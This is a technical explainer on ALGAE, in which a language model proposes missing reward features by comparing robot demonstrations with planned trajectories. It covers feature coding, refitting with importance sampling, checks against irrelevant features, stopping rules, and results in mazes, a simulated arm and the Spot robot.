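In the earlier scene with three paths past a laptop, the reward that measures only length is highest for the short path. ALGAE would therefore pair the demonstration (length 11, nearness 2) with that path (length 10, nearness 4). The demonstration's extra length lowers its reward by 0.231 under the fitted weight. Something else must have made up for that, and nearness is a candidate because it is lower by 2 in the demonstration. Any weight on nearness below about −0.12 would give the demonstration the higher reward.

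The main argument for using the current reward's optimum as the alternative is that no trajectory scores higher, so the current reward can never explain why the person chose the demonstration instead. Unless the person made a mistake or a known feature has the wrong weight, the explanation must be a feature missing from the set.

Other alternatives lack this property. Suppose the engineer had chosen the long path as the alternative, with length 13 and nearness 0. The demonstration is shorter, so the known feature already explains the person's choice. The demonstration also passes closer to the laptop, so a language model asked what the demonstration did better might answer that it stayed nearer to the laptop, the opposite of what the person wanted.

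**Random behaviour** makes this problem worse. The length-only reward already makes the demonstration about 25 times as likely as a wandering path with a length of 25 and a nearness of 9, so little is left to explain. The two paths also differ in smoothness, in the tilt of the cup and perhaps in whether the cup arrives at all. Each difference correctly describes what the demonstration did better, but most are useless. Any distant alternative has this drawback. Comparing the demonstration with a random path mainly shows what competent behaviour looks like, which helps only when the reward has almost no features yet.

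**Samples from the fitted model** cover everything that the current features allow, so they are less likely than a single optimum to match the demonstration on the missing feature by accident, but they also contrast less with it. In the three-path scene, about 35 per cent of the samples would be the demonstrated path. Average nearness is 2.44 in the samples and 2 in the demonstrations, while the optimum has a nearness of 4. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) describes the same difficulty with text. When two collections overlap heavily, GPT-3 may not be able to tell from random samples how they differ, so the system picks samples that represent the difference. For a reward, one way to do this is to keep only the samples that score higher than the demonstration under the current reward.

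PARED, a method from *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), also uses samples. It trains a classifier to tell expert responses from the current language model's responses, and refits it on recent responses as the model changes. PARED cannot discover a missing feature because practitioners choose the features in advance. The refitting is still worth copying, since old samples show faults that the model may no longer have.

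Comparing the demonstration with **an earlier policy** mostly recovers features that the engineer has since added. Comparing the earlier policy with the current one is more useful because it shows what an update has changed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview. They found undocumented changes, including a rise from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent in the share of answers containing tables.

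**A minimally edited demonstration**, such as the same motion with the cup ten centimetres closer to the laptop, gives the cleanest contrast. But the engineer must already suspect that the laptop matters to make this edit, and must then ask the demonstrator whether the edited version is worse. The method therefore works well for confirming a candidate feature but poorly for finding one. A possible compromise is to use the trajectory closest to the demonstration among those that the current reward scores higher than the demonstration. The known features still could not explain the person's choice, and there would be fewer incidental differences than with the optimum. Peng and colleagues tested only the optimum, so the case for this compromise and for the order of preference here rests on reasoning alone.

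### When several features fit the same pair

The three-path example has only two measurements per path. In a real recording, the same two paths would differ on dozens of measurements, many of which would vary together. Suppose the apple lies beside the laptop in this scene too, so that nearness to the apple is also 4, 2 and 0 on the short, middle and long paths. With weights of −2 on length and −1.5 on nearness, the demonstrated path has a probability of 0.58 whether nearness is measured to the laptop or the apple. More demonstrations in this scene cannot distinguish the two candidates, even if the engineer holds some back for testing.

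As with the laptop that stood in for the person's body, changing the scene solves the problem. Suppose the engineer moves the apple to the far side of the table, so that its nearness becomes 0, 2 and 4, and the person still takes the middle path. The laptop reward again gives that path a probability of 0.58, but the apple reward gives it less than 0.01. This one demonstration favours the laptop reward over the apple reward by about 86 to 1.

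There is also a quick check that needs no refitting. Merker and colleagues observe that a feature people consistently optimise varies little across their demonstrations. If the values of a proposed feature vary widely, the person probably wasn't attending to it. A steady value is weaker evidence that they were, because the scene itself may have kept it steady.

Some features matter only occasionally, and one pair will usually miss them. Kempf and colleagues worked with many pairs. They collected answers from two language models to 1,000 real user prompts, had a third model describe the differences within each pair, grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group as a hypothesis. A judge model then tested the hypotheses on 500 prompts that had played no part in generating them. (The language-model baseline in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also goes pair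 by pair before it summarises or clusters.)

One model in the study had received extra training on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gives harmful advice was correct every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 per cent of the test pairs. At that rate, about 20 random pairs give an even chance of seeing the difference at least once. A demonstrator's concern can matter just as rarely. If it matters only when the cup is full and a child is nearby, a pair from an ordinary run will not show it.

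Researchers have tested multiple pairs and checks on held-out data, but on text. ALGAE's published prompts each contain one demonstration and one alternative. Peng and colleagues moved the objects and goals to test the learned reward, but did not report varying the scene to help the language model choose a feature.

### When the model names the plausible feature

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models find the real pattern in data or one that only sounds right. The researchers built datasets from known rules, such as admitting students who have an A in maths, and measured how many of the rules each method recovered. The best result fell from 93.8 per cent in the simplest cases to 38.8 per cent as they made the tasks harder, for instance by flipping some outcomes at random, adding irrelevant features, requiring combinations of features or expressing features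 indirectly in the text. Robot demonstrations have several of these difficulties at once, because people are inconsistent and tables hold irrelevant objects.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) reports a harder test. An agent searched large tables of data for 351 planted causes of outcomes, with no hints about where to look. The tables included decoys, which correlate with a real cause because something else influences both. The agent recovered 51 per cent of the causes, and 47 per cent of its proposals were correct. In most of the failures, it had found a relevant variable but described its effect wrongly, for example by giving the wrong threshold or conditions.

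The same can happen with a reward. A feature may correctly involve the laptop but wrongly measure the cup's average distance from it, if the person only minds the cup being directly above the keyboard. Testing several ways of coding a correctly named quantity is therefore worthwhile.

A second experiment by Kempf and colleagues shows a failure that held-out tests would not catch. They compared a small language model with a version trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is female. The comparison revealed shorter, less detailed and sometimes garbled answers, which were real side effects of the training, but it did not reveal the assumption. The researchers later found that the assumption had never appeared in the collected answers, and that few of the prompts gave it a chance to appear.

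Comparing a person with a planner can also turn up differences that the person doesn't care about. People move an arm less smoothly than a planner does, and perhaps more slowly. "The demonstration moves more slowly" might hold for every demonstration, including held-out ones, even though the person would be happy for the arm to go faster. A held-out test can establish that a feature separates people from planners, but to learn whether people care about that feature, the engineer has to ask them or show them an edited run. If a concern never affects the recorded motion, as with the assumption about gender, only a new scene can reveal it.

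**Unusual preferences** are harder still. Peng and colleagues state that ALGAE works only when the language model's prior agrees with the desired behaviour. Suppose a wooden bowl next to the laptop is an heirloom, and the person steers around the bowl and ignores the laptop. A language model will very likely name the laptop, and the Spot prompt's instruction to be sensible for the goal makes this even more likely. If the bowl later moves, the new demonstrations will be evidence against the laptop, but someone or something else must still add the bowl to the list of candidates.

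Requesting several candidates makes the bowl more likely to come up, especially if the prompt explicitly invites unlikely ones. Both of the text systems built on GPT-3 asked for multiple hypotheses. The goal-driven system rewrote many of them before testing each one, because GPT-3 often described a whole collection when the test needed a statement about a single text. Answers to a contrastive query may need similar rewriting. For example, "It stays further away than the other one" compares two trajectories, but a feature has to be a quantity that code can compute for one trajectory alone.

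Coding the distance to every object in the scene is cruder, but it does not depend on the language model's plausibility judgments. The engineer can also ask the person. FLEX does this through typed corrections, but the FLEX paper reports that the system's reliance on common sense still fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A typed correction tells the system that the bowl matters, but FLEX also uses a language model to infer the purpose behind the correction and extend the feature to similar objects, which are irrelevant if the bowl matters because it is an heirloom.

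### When the model misreads the numbers

In the simulated coffee task, the prompt contains 4,074 numbers for each pair of trajectories. Peng and colleagues include the code that assembles each state and identify the six values that give the positions of the person and the laptop. To see that the demonstration stays away from the laptop, the language model still has to find the hand's coordinates in every state and compare them with the laptop's.

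Language models are poorly suited to this. *TurnBack* (2025), a benchmark that tests them on retracing routes, attributes many errors to the handling of coordinates. A typical tokeniser splits 52.5167 into "52", ".", "516" and "7", so a tiny change in position can make the input look completely different. Training also does not reward numbers that are nearly right. As a result, the models produce routes that sound sensible but go to the wrong place.

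Pictures don't remove the difficulty. In *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025), 52 per cent of the errors on robot gripper trajectories came from misjudging the direction of motion.

Long records make the task harder. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well language models find mistakes in records of software agents at work. On the longest quarter of the records, their accuracy at locating the first error fell by 10.79 to 21.67 percentage points. Accuracy fell much less for a version of Gemini that reasons before answering than for the version without reasoning, so newer models may be less affected by length. However, the benchmark used text records rather than columns of coordinates.

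The closest test of the comparison itself is *Video Action Differencing* (Burgess, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses 549 pairs of videos of people doing the same thing, such as a squat or a surgical knot. Annotators marked how the two performances in each pair differed. GPT-4o, the model behind ALGAE, found 41.7 per cent of the differences. When the researchers supplied a difference and asked only which video it applied to, GPT-4o was right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in seeing the differences rather than in thinking of what they might be. The models tested all date from 2024, and later ones may well do better.

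Burgess and colleagues improved on this a little by splitting the task into steps. One model proposed likely differences from the name of the action alone, a second step located the frames where each would be visible, and a third compared those frames. With GPT-4o comparing the frames, accuracy rose to 56.3 per cent. On the easy pairs it was 62.7 per cent, compared with 50.1 per cent when the method picked frames at random. On the hardest pairs, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent even when the annotators had marked the right frames.

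Unlike a video, a robot's record already contains coordinates, so ordinary code can compare the two trajectories. The code could compute each trajectory's closest approach to each object, average height and largest tilt, and give the language model a short table instead of 4,074 numbers. The pairs of length and nearness in the three-path scene are a small version of such a table. Peng and colleagues did not test this approach. The table would contain only quantities that somebody thought to compute, so the language model could not use it to identify a concern missing from both the reward and the table.

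The language model could also write and run its own measurements, but it can make geometric mistakes in them. According to *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026), earlier Qwen models often applied coordinate transforms backwards or confused two conventions for writing rotations, and such errors affected 47.3 to 81.8 per cent of the calculations they ran. Testing each measurement on a pose with a known answer, such as an upright cup whose tilt should be zero, would expose many of these mistakes before the comparison.

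## Adding the feature, refitting the reward and deciding when to stop

A contrastive query returns a phrase such as "distance from the laptop", which a planner cannot use directly. ALGAE therefore queries the language model again, with the raw trajectories and the feature description, to get code that computes the feature. Peng and colleagues add the resulting function to the feature set, refit all the weights on the same demonstrations and have the planner compute a new best trajectory. They call this second stage *reward validation* because it ends by comparing the new trajectory with the demonstration.

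### From a phrase to a function

To write the code, the language model has to know where each quantity sits in the recorded state. In the simulated coffee task, the 97 numbers are seven joint angles, nine rotation values and then three coordinates for each of the arm's seven links, and finally the positions of the person and the laptop. Counting from zero, the hand's horizontal position is in columns 88 and 89, and the laptop's is in columns 94 and 95. Nearness to the laptop then takes a few lines of Python:

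```python
import numpy as np

def nearness_to_laptop(trajs, margin=0.4):
    # trajs has the shape (trajectories, 21 states, 97 numbers)
    hand = trajs[:, :, 88:90]
    laptop = trajs[:, :, 94:96]
    distance = np.linalg.norm(hand - laptop, axis=2)
    return np.maximum(0, margin - distance).sum(axis=1)
```

For each state in a path, the function measures the horizontal distance from hand to laptop and, if the distance is less than 0.4, adds the shortfall to the path's score. A path that never comes closer than 0.4 scores 0. A path with three states inside that margin, at distances of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. The function's form follows an example in the prompts of *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*.

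The phrase "distance from the laptop" leaves the engineer several choices when coding the feature, including the margin, which is the distance beyond which the reward stops rising. With no margin, the reward would keep rising with distance, and the robot might carry the coffee to the far edge of the table. Refitting cannot correct a bad margin, because the weight only scales the feature's output. The engineer can code the feature with margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and see which version explains the demonstrations best.

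The function also reads the laptop's position from the state. A language model that has seen only one scene could instead copy the laptop's coordinates into the code as constants. Both versions give the same values until the laptop moves. The FLEX prompt includes an instruction to write code that still works when the objects are in other positions. An engineer can test the code by shifting the hand and the laptop by the same amount, which should leave the value unchanged.

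A missing absolute value can do more damage than a poor margin. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward for a simulated robot that feeds a patient. The spoon approached from the front in most of the training runs, so the signed difference between spoon and mouth tracked the distance well. The learned reward was higher when that difference was smaller, so the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. Nobody had coded this mistake, since the reward was a neural network trained on comparisons between pairs of runs, but a language model could easily write the same error into a reward function.

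The same experiments support writing features as code. In a task where the robot scratches an itch, the network had all the necessary low-level measurements but failed to learn what counts as a scratch, even with more data and a larger network. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a single input recording whether the robot had scratched.

### Refitting all the weights

ALGAE refits every weight because a new feature can change what the old ones should be, as it did in the scene with three paths past a laptop. The refit needs Z, the sum of exp(R(τ)) over every possible trajectory, which nobody can compute in full for a real arm. ALGAE estimates the sum by *importance sampling*. The method draws trajectories from some convenient distribution q and corrects for how often q produces each one. Multiplying and dividing every term by q(τ) leaves the sum unchanged:

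Z = Σ exp(R(τ)) = Σ q(τ) · w(τ), where w(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)

The right-hand side is the average of w over trajectories drawn from q. With M draws, the estimates of Z and of the expected feature counts are

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ w(τⱼ)

E[φ] ≈ Σ w(τⱼ)·φ(τⱼ) / Σ w(τⱼ)

The fitting procedure then uses the second estimate as the expected count.

The estimate of Z is right on average for any q that can produce every trajectory, but a single estimate may be far off. Suppose there are 10,000 trajectories, one with a reward of 10 and the rest with 0, so that Z is about 32,000. A uniform sample of 100 misses the high-reward trajectory 99 times in 100, which gives an estimate of 10,000. Otherwise the estimate is about 2.2 million. If q instead picks the high-reward trajectory half the time, 100 draws typically give an estimate within about 4 per cent of Z.

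In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) give the ideal q as proportional to exp(R(τ)), because every w then equals Z. Nobody can sample from this q at the start, because the reward is still changing, so their method alternates between adjusting the reward and moving q towards the trajectories the current reward favours. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a few steps of reinforcement learning after each reward adjustment can be enough.

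In their work on teaching features one at a time, Bobu and colleagues treat the samples as if they already followed the current reward. The correction then drops out, and the slope is the average count in the demonstrations minus the average count in the samples. (Their printed update subtracts this slope from the weights, but an implementation has to add it to make the demonstrations more probable.) This shortcut is safe only while the samples continue to follow the reward as it changes. Finn and colleagues showed that dropping the correction otherwise gives an inconsistent estimate of the likelihood and fails to recover good cost functions.

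Stale samples are especially risky after a feature is added. Suppose every sample comes from the old reward and passes over the laptop, while every demonstration has a nearness of 0. Increasing the penalty on nearness then leaves the demonstrations' reward unchanged but shrinks the estimate of Z, so the apparent likelihood rises without limit. If the set of paths is finite, it eventually implies a probability above 1. Finn and colleagues encountered unbounded objectives of this kind with small batches of samples, and had to add the demonstrations to the samples to prevent the problem. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes the same remedy as sampling from an even mixture of q and the demonstrations' distribution. An engineer should therefore draw new samples after adding a feature and include the demonstrations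 among them.

The feature's scale also affects its weight. A length in centimetres needs a weight one hundredth the size of the weight for the same length in metres, so any penalty on large weights depends on the choice of unit. Bobu and colleagues normalise each learned feature so that the weights reflect relative importance. In the version of their method that learns during a task, a new feature starts with a weight of 0, so adding it changes nothing until the person's input changes the weight.

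### Checks on the new feature

Peng and colleagues do not describe any separate tests of the generated code. A wrong function can go unnoticed because refitting the reward will still give it some weight. An engineer should therefore run at least five checks.

1. **It runs.** The function should return one finite number per trajectory, including for a scene with no laptop. The FLEX examples average over all matching objects, and the one for the robot arm divides by at least 1 so that an absent object does not cause an error.

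2. **It varies between trajectories.** If the feature has the same value c everywhere, a weight α multiplies both exp(R(τ)) and Z by exp(αc), and the two factors cancel. The demonstrations then say nothing about α. A constant value often means that the code reads the wrong columns or that the margin is too small for any path to enter.

3. **It is not a copy of a known feature.** ALGAE's prompts for the maze and the arm ask for a feature that is not on the list, but the language model could rename an old one. If the new feature equals a·φ₁ + b, only the combination θ₁ + α·a affects the probabilities, and the refit can split it between the two weights in any way. An engineer can detect this by predicting the new feature from the known ones across a varied set of sampled paths. Only a near-perfect prediction should count as failure. In the three-path scene, nearness had a correlation of −0.98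 with length and was still the missing feature.

4. **Its fitted sign makes sense.** The name is a poor guide to the expected sign. The FLEX prompt for the robot arm contains an example called `distance_to_book`, whose value rises as the hand gets *closer* to the book. The corresponding example for the maze rises as the robot moves away. The engineer should compute the feature for one near path and one far path, write down the expected sign and only then fit. If the code is right and the sign is still wrong, the feature may be standing in for something else that is missing.

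5. **It makes held-out demonstrations more probable.** The likelihood of the demonstrations used for fitting cannot fall when a feature joins the set, because a weight of 0 is always available. Useless features pass that test as well as useful ones. For similar models in machine translation, Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra, in *A Maximum Entropy Approach*, suggest setting some data aside and discarding any feature that does not raise the likelihood there. With three demonstrations, this means fitting on two, scoring the third and repeating for each of the three.

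Moving the objects makes the last check much stronger. Demonstrations of the same scene share its incidental details, so holding out a whole scene is better than holding out one demonstration from each scene.

### How irrelevant features gain weight

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the two routes are equally long, and the person has no preference. The feature set still includes "passes on the window side", with a value of 1 or 0. If two of three demonstrations happen to take the window side, the fitted weight is ln 2, or about 0.69. The planner always picks the route with the highest reward, so it will choose the window side whenever the routes are equally long. If length has a weight of −2 per metre, the robot will even take a detour of up to about 35 centimetres to pass on the window side.

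The held-out check works here. Fitting on the two window-side demonstrations increases the feature's weight without limit, so the third demonstration gets a probability close to 0, compared with one half without the feature. But all three demonstrations will take the same side a quarter of the time, and then the check fails because each held-out demonstration agrees with the other two.

Such accidents are likely when the list of features is long and there are few demonstrations. Suppose there are ten irrelevant features, each independently as likely to be higher on the demonstrated path as on the alternative. With three demonstrations, the chance that at least one feature differs in the same direction every time is 94 per cent. With ten demonstrations, it is 2 per cent. Peng and colleagues collected three demonstrations for each task on the legged robot Spot, so they had good reason to keep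 the list short.

Much larger datasets don't necessarily remove the problem. Tien and colleagues studied a task in which a simulated arm had to reach a target, and the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort spent. The state also included joint angles and rotation speeds. Fast rotation correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, so the learned reward increased slightly with rotation speed. The robot trained on it folded its arm and spun. Performance fell almost linearly as the researchers left in more irrelevant features.

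Adding one feature at a time keeps the list short. In the maximum-entropy model, if features add up in the reward, two missing features cannot improve the fit together unless at least one would improve it alone. This follows from the argument behind the derivative test, which also shows that if neither candidate has a gap, no combination of weights on the two improves the fit. The procedure can still miss an interaction, such as a laptop that matters only when the cup is full, because an interaction needs its own feature.

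The order in which features are added can still mislead, because an irrelevant feature may gain weight in ALGAE's early rounds by partly replacing one that is still missing. Refitting after the missing feature is added can remove that weight. Tien and colleagues found a similar effect in the feeding task. When they left the food particles out of the reward model's inputs, the model put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth and gave some weight to irrelevant joint measurements. The robot's success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent.

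Unlike ALGAE, FLEX can remove features. In one of its test sequences, a user who sees only a bowl on the table tells the robot to go near it, although the bowl doesn't matter. When the bowl and a laptop later overlap, the old feature pulls the arm towards the bowl while the new one pushes it away from the laptop. The user then says to ignore the bowl, and a language model judges whether the task still needs each feature. This step was wrong in 4 of 105 trials in the maze. If no person gives a correction, an engineer could refit the reward with each feature left out in turn and delete those whose absence does not lower the held-out likelihood. The best time to do this is after adding a new feature and refitting, when the old weights may have fallen.

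Other methods control irrelevant features differently, for example with the masking penalty of Hwang and colleagues. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) generates a large set of polynomials of the state variables and selects those whose values correlate best with the probabilities of trajectories. This method needs no language model, but a polynomial of joint positions is harder for a person to check than "nearness to laptop". *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) searches over whole reward programs instead of adding features to a weighted sum.

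### When to stop

ALGAE stops when the learned trajectory is close enough to the demonstration. For this, Peng and colleagues use the set of features on which the true reward depends, written φ*, and stop when

‖φ*(τ_learned) − φ*(τ_demo)‖ ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the straight-line distance between the two lists of feature counts, and ε is a threshold chosen in advance. The rule works in a simulator because the researchers wrote the true reward themselves. A deployed system can't use it because it has no access to φ*, which already includes the missing features.

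Peng and colleagues name this as a limitation. The rule gives the loop information that a real robot lacks. If the language model picks the wrong object, the true features still differ and ALGAE tries again, but once it picks the right one, ALGAE stops before it can add anything irrelevant. ALGAE's scores therefore show how well it can find and weight features when it has a reliable signal for whether to continue.

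A useful test for missing features has to use information that was not used in the fit. Distance measured in the current features does not work, because refitting makes the average counts of those features match even when another feature is missing.

The easiest candidate for a stopping rule is **held-out likelihood**, where the search ends once a new feature no longer makes unseen demonstrations more probable. But a failed proposal shows only that this feature did not help, and the language model may have missed a better one. There is also no target value, since nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from the person's own inconsistency.

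More seriously, a reward can predict held-out data well and still produce very poor behaviour. Tien and colleagues trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons per task and tested them on comparisons from new runs. They then trained one robot on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
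| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The held-out runs resembled the training runs, but a robot that maximises the reward searches through behaviour unlike either. In the reaching task, the reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but ranked a spinning folded arm above both. A linear reward with three readable features has fewer ways to fail like this than a neural network, though one badly coded feature would be enough to cause this failure. The planner therefore has to run before anyone accepts the reward, preferably in scenes that no demonstration covered.

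**The remaining gap in the raw state** can be measured without a feature list. The engineer compares the learned path with the demonstration number by number and stops when the differences are small. But the size of a difference doesn't show how much it matters. Passing the obstacle on the other side produces a large difference that the person may not care about, while tipping the cup a few degrees produces a small difference but spills the coffee. The 97 numbers in the raw state also mix angles, positions and rotation values, so the total difference depends on the units.

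Testing each number separately avoids adding unlike units, but about five of 97 independent tests would come out significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Training a classifier to tell the person's paths from the planner's is more flexible, but a stopping rule based on it would probably never be met, because people always move a little differently from planners. A raw-state gap is more useful for showing where two paths still diverge than for deciding whether the divergence matters.

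**A person's judgement** is the ideal, according to Peng and colleagues. A person can dismiss a harmless difference and notice a concern that no feature measures, but can judge only the scenes they are shown. In the fourth stage of the FLEX sequence, a phone and the laptop overlap. The robot has a feature only for the laptop, but it avoids both objects, and the user says "Good". When the laptop is removed in the fifth stage, the robot no longer avoids the phone.

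The FLEX researchers built this sequence to expose the problem, so it does not show how often people would be fooled in practice. Their study with twelve participants was also easier than real use because the interface displayed the desired trajectory beside the robot's, while a person at home would have to imagine it. Showing the robot's plans for several object arrangements, with each object absent from at least one, would have revealed the missing phone feature.

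The substitutes fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. An engineer could accept features only while they improve the fit on held-out scenes, then show a person the planned behaviour in rearranged scenes, and use the raw-state gap to locate any remaining difference. Nobody has tested this combination with ALGAE. The engineer should also record why the loop ended. If it ended because every proposal failed while the demonstrations remained improbable, the demonstrator's choices may depend on a quantity that nobody recorded.

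### What people still supply

Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE can define missing features "without any human input". This is accurate for the step from a pair of trajectories to a new function, but people contribute a good deal before and after it:

- The demonstrations. For Spot, a person steered the robot through each task three times by remote control.
- The description of the task and the scene, including hints such as the fragile cup that is at risk of slipping.
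- The recorded state. Someone chose its variables and wrote the code that assembles them. On Spot, image-segmentation and captioning models supplied the names and positions of the objects.
- The decision to stop. In the simulated experiments, this came from the true features and a threshold that the researchers set.
- The text from which the language model learned what people usually care about.

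FLEX also needs the typed corrections, and somebody has to list properties for every object, such as "electronic" for the phone.

ALGAE requires less human effort than the earlier method of Bobu and colleagues, in which a person teaches each missing feature by hand. For the laptop, the person holds the robot arm directly above it and moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. Bobu and colleagues call this recording a *feature trace*. They assume that the feature's value decreases steadily along the trace, so every pair of states yields a comparison, and a trace of 21 states gives 210. The person still has to provide several traces from different directions and heights for each feature. ALGAE replaces this work with two queries to a language model, and an engineer doesn't have to write the feature function either. It reuses the original demonstrations to refit the reward, so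 the person doesn't have to repeat the task.

The traces contain information that ALGAE has to guess. The point where the person stops moving the arm shows how far from the laptop is far enough, while the margin of 0.4 in the code above comes from an example in a prompt. If the demonstrations never pass near that boundary, refitting can't reveal the right value. Asking the person how close is too close would settle it, but would require one new label.

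## What tests in mazes, simulators and on robots have shown

An experimenter who knows the true reward can test a method by removing one feature and checking whether the method recovers it. Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE this way in 2024, in three small mazes, on a simulated arm and on the legged robot Spot. Their results are still the most direct evidence that a language model can find a missing feature by comparing trajectories. Later work either gives the method extra human input or has a language model write the whole reward from scratch.

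### How Peng and colleagues set up the tests

Each maze is a grid of 5 by 5 squares, and each trajectory has nine states. In GridRobot the agent should keep away from a stove, in Lavaland it should keep away from lava, and in Island it should stop for a drink of water. The mazes also contain objects that don't matter, such as a ball, so a method can pick the wrong features. Planning is very easy because only 70 paths lead from one corner to the opposite corner in eight moves, so a failure would almost certainly come from the features or the weights.

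The arm tests used the simulated coffee task, in which 97 numbers describe each state. The hidden preference concerned the laptop, the table, the cup's orientation or the person. GPT-4o proposed the features in every experiment.

Peng and colleagues learned each reward in one scene and tested it in others. In one set of tests they moved the goal, to detect rewards that encoded only a route. In the other they moved the object that mattered, to detect rewards tied to a place instead of to the object. They sampled five test scenes and repeated the experiments with three random seeds.

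The score is the *normalised reward*. The planner finds the best trajectory under the learned reward, and the true reward R of that trajectory is then placed on a scale between the worst and best available ones:

normalised reward = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

A score of 1 means the robot did as well as it could have, but scores below 1 are harder to interpret because they depend on how bad the worst trajectory is. In the scene with three paths past a laptop, suppose the true weights are −2 on length and −1.5 on nearness. The short path has a reward of −26, the demonstrated path −25 and the long path −26, so the short path scores 0. If the planner could also choose a wandering path with length 25 and nearness 9, the worst reward would be −63.5 and the short path would score 0.97, even though it passes just as close to the laptop. For comparison, a random choice would score between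 0.53 and 0.62 in the mazes and between 0.34 and 0.39 on the arm.

Random choice was one of four comparison methods. The other three are Full-State, LM-Feature and LM-Reward. Full-State learns from the raw state. LM-Feature gets features from GPT-4o without giving it any trajectories, then fits the weights to the demonstrations. LM-Reward gets the weights from GPT-4o as well, so it does not use the demonstrations.

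### Clear success in the mazes, mixed results on the arm

ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 in all six maze tests. LM-Feature scored between 0.77 and 0.90, LM-Reward between 0.72 and 0.83, and Full-State did about as well as picking a path at random. The arm results are less even:

| Hidden preference | What moved | ALGAE | LM-Feature | LM-Reward | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Goal | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
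| Laptop | Object | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Table | Goal | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Table | Object | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Orientation | Goal | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Orientation | Object | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Human | Goal | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Human | Object | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

Peng and colleagues' table doesn't quite support their claim that ALGAE beats the comparison methods "across all features". When the hidden concern was the person's position, LM-Reward scored 0.67 to ALGAE's 0.66 with moved goals, and the two tied at 0.53 with moved objects. Peng and colleagues also describe orientation as the task on which the prompting baselines came close, and explain that a robot can keep a cup upright while also pursuing irrelevant features. But ALGAE led by 0.15 on orientation with moved goals, and the explanation doesn't cover its lack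 of a lead on the task involving the person's position.

Several of ALGAE's other leads are too small to distinguish from noise. For the table preference with moved goals, ALGAE scored 0.68 (standard error 0.12) and LM-Feature scored 0.51 (standard error 0.16), so the difference of 0.17 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.20. ALGAE's lead is clear only for the laptop preference, where it beat the better baseline by 0.27 and 0.32, with standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.08. All the standard errors are rough, because there were only three seeds. The results suggest that ALGAE worked very well for one arm preference and probably helped with two others.

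The results also do not show what went wrong in the weaker cases. Where the score was 0.66, GPT-4o may have named the wrong feature in some runs, or named the right one but coded it badly, or the demonstrations may not have determined the weights. Counting how often GPT-4o named the hidden preference would have helped to separate these explanations, but Peng and colleagues report only the behaviour of the finished reward. ALGAE's stopping rule also used the true features, which gave it help that the baselines lacked.

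Fitting the weights to demonstrations helped in the mazes, where LM-Feature scored 0.84 and LM-Reward, whose weights GPT-4o guessed, scored 0.79. It didn't help on the arm, where LM-Feature averaged 0.53 over the eight tests and LM-Reward 0.58. A likely reason is that the baselines include many irrelevant features, which can more easily gain weight by coincidence when the motion is complicated. Full-State had the same problem more severely and averaged 0.37 on the arm, exactly the average for random choice.

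### Two missing features, and a real robot

Peng and colleagues also tested ALGAE with two features removed together: the water and a dinosaur in Island, and the laptop and the cup's orientation on the arm. ALGAE's score rose from one round to the next in both tasks, but the results appear only in a chart, without values in the text. The chart's lines for the two prompting baselines are flat because those methods run only once, so their flatness means little. This experiment is the only test of ALGAE's central idea, that a second missing feature becomes visible after the first has been added. Nobody has published a test with five or ten missing features, where wrong guesses would have more chances to accumulate.

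Peng and colleagues gave Spot three tasks, with three demonstrations of each, in a room that held a watering can, a plant pot, an apple, a towel and a textbook. To pick up the watering can, Spot had to stand at the right distance from it. To water the plant, it had to raise its hand to a suitable height above the pot. To throw away a wet rag, it had to carry the rag clear of the textbook. At test time, they moved the can, changed the height of the pot or moved the textbook. They ran three test scenes per task, with three seeds.

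ALGAE beat LM-Reward and random choice, and its margin over LM-Reward was wider than in the simulators. Peng and colleagues attribute the wider margin to clutter, because LM-Reward had written features for the robot's position relative to every object in the room. In the watering task, the feature is the distance to a height that can be learned only from the demonstrations, so a language model could not supply it from the list of objects alone.

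The hardware test was easier than the simulated arm test in that GPT-4o had fewer numbers to compare. Each Spot trajectory has five states of ten numbers, so two trajectories gave it 100 numbers, while the arm prompt had 4,074. Peng and colleagues also restricted the robot to poses in safe zones, in case a wrong reward made it do something drastic. That was sensible, but it means the experiment can't show how badly Spot would have behaved under a wrong reward without the restriction.

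### A rerun with typed corrections

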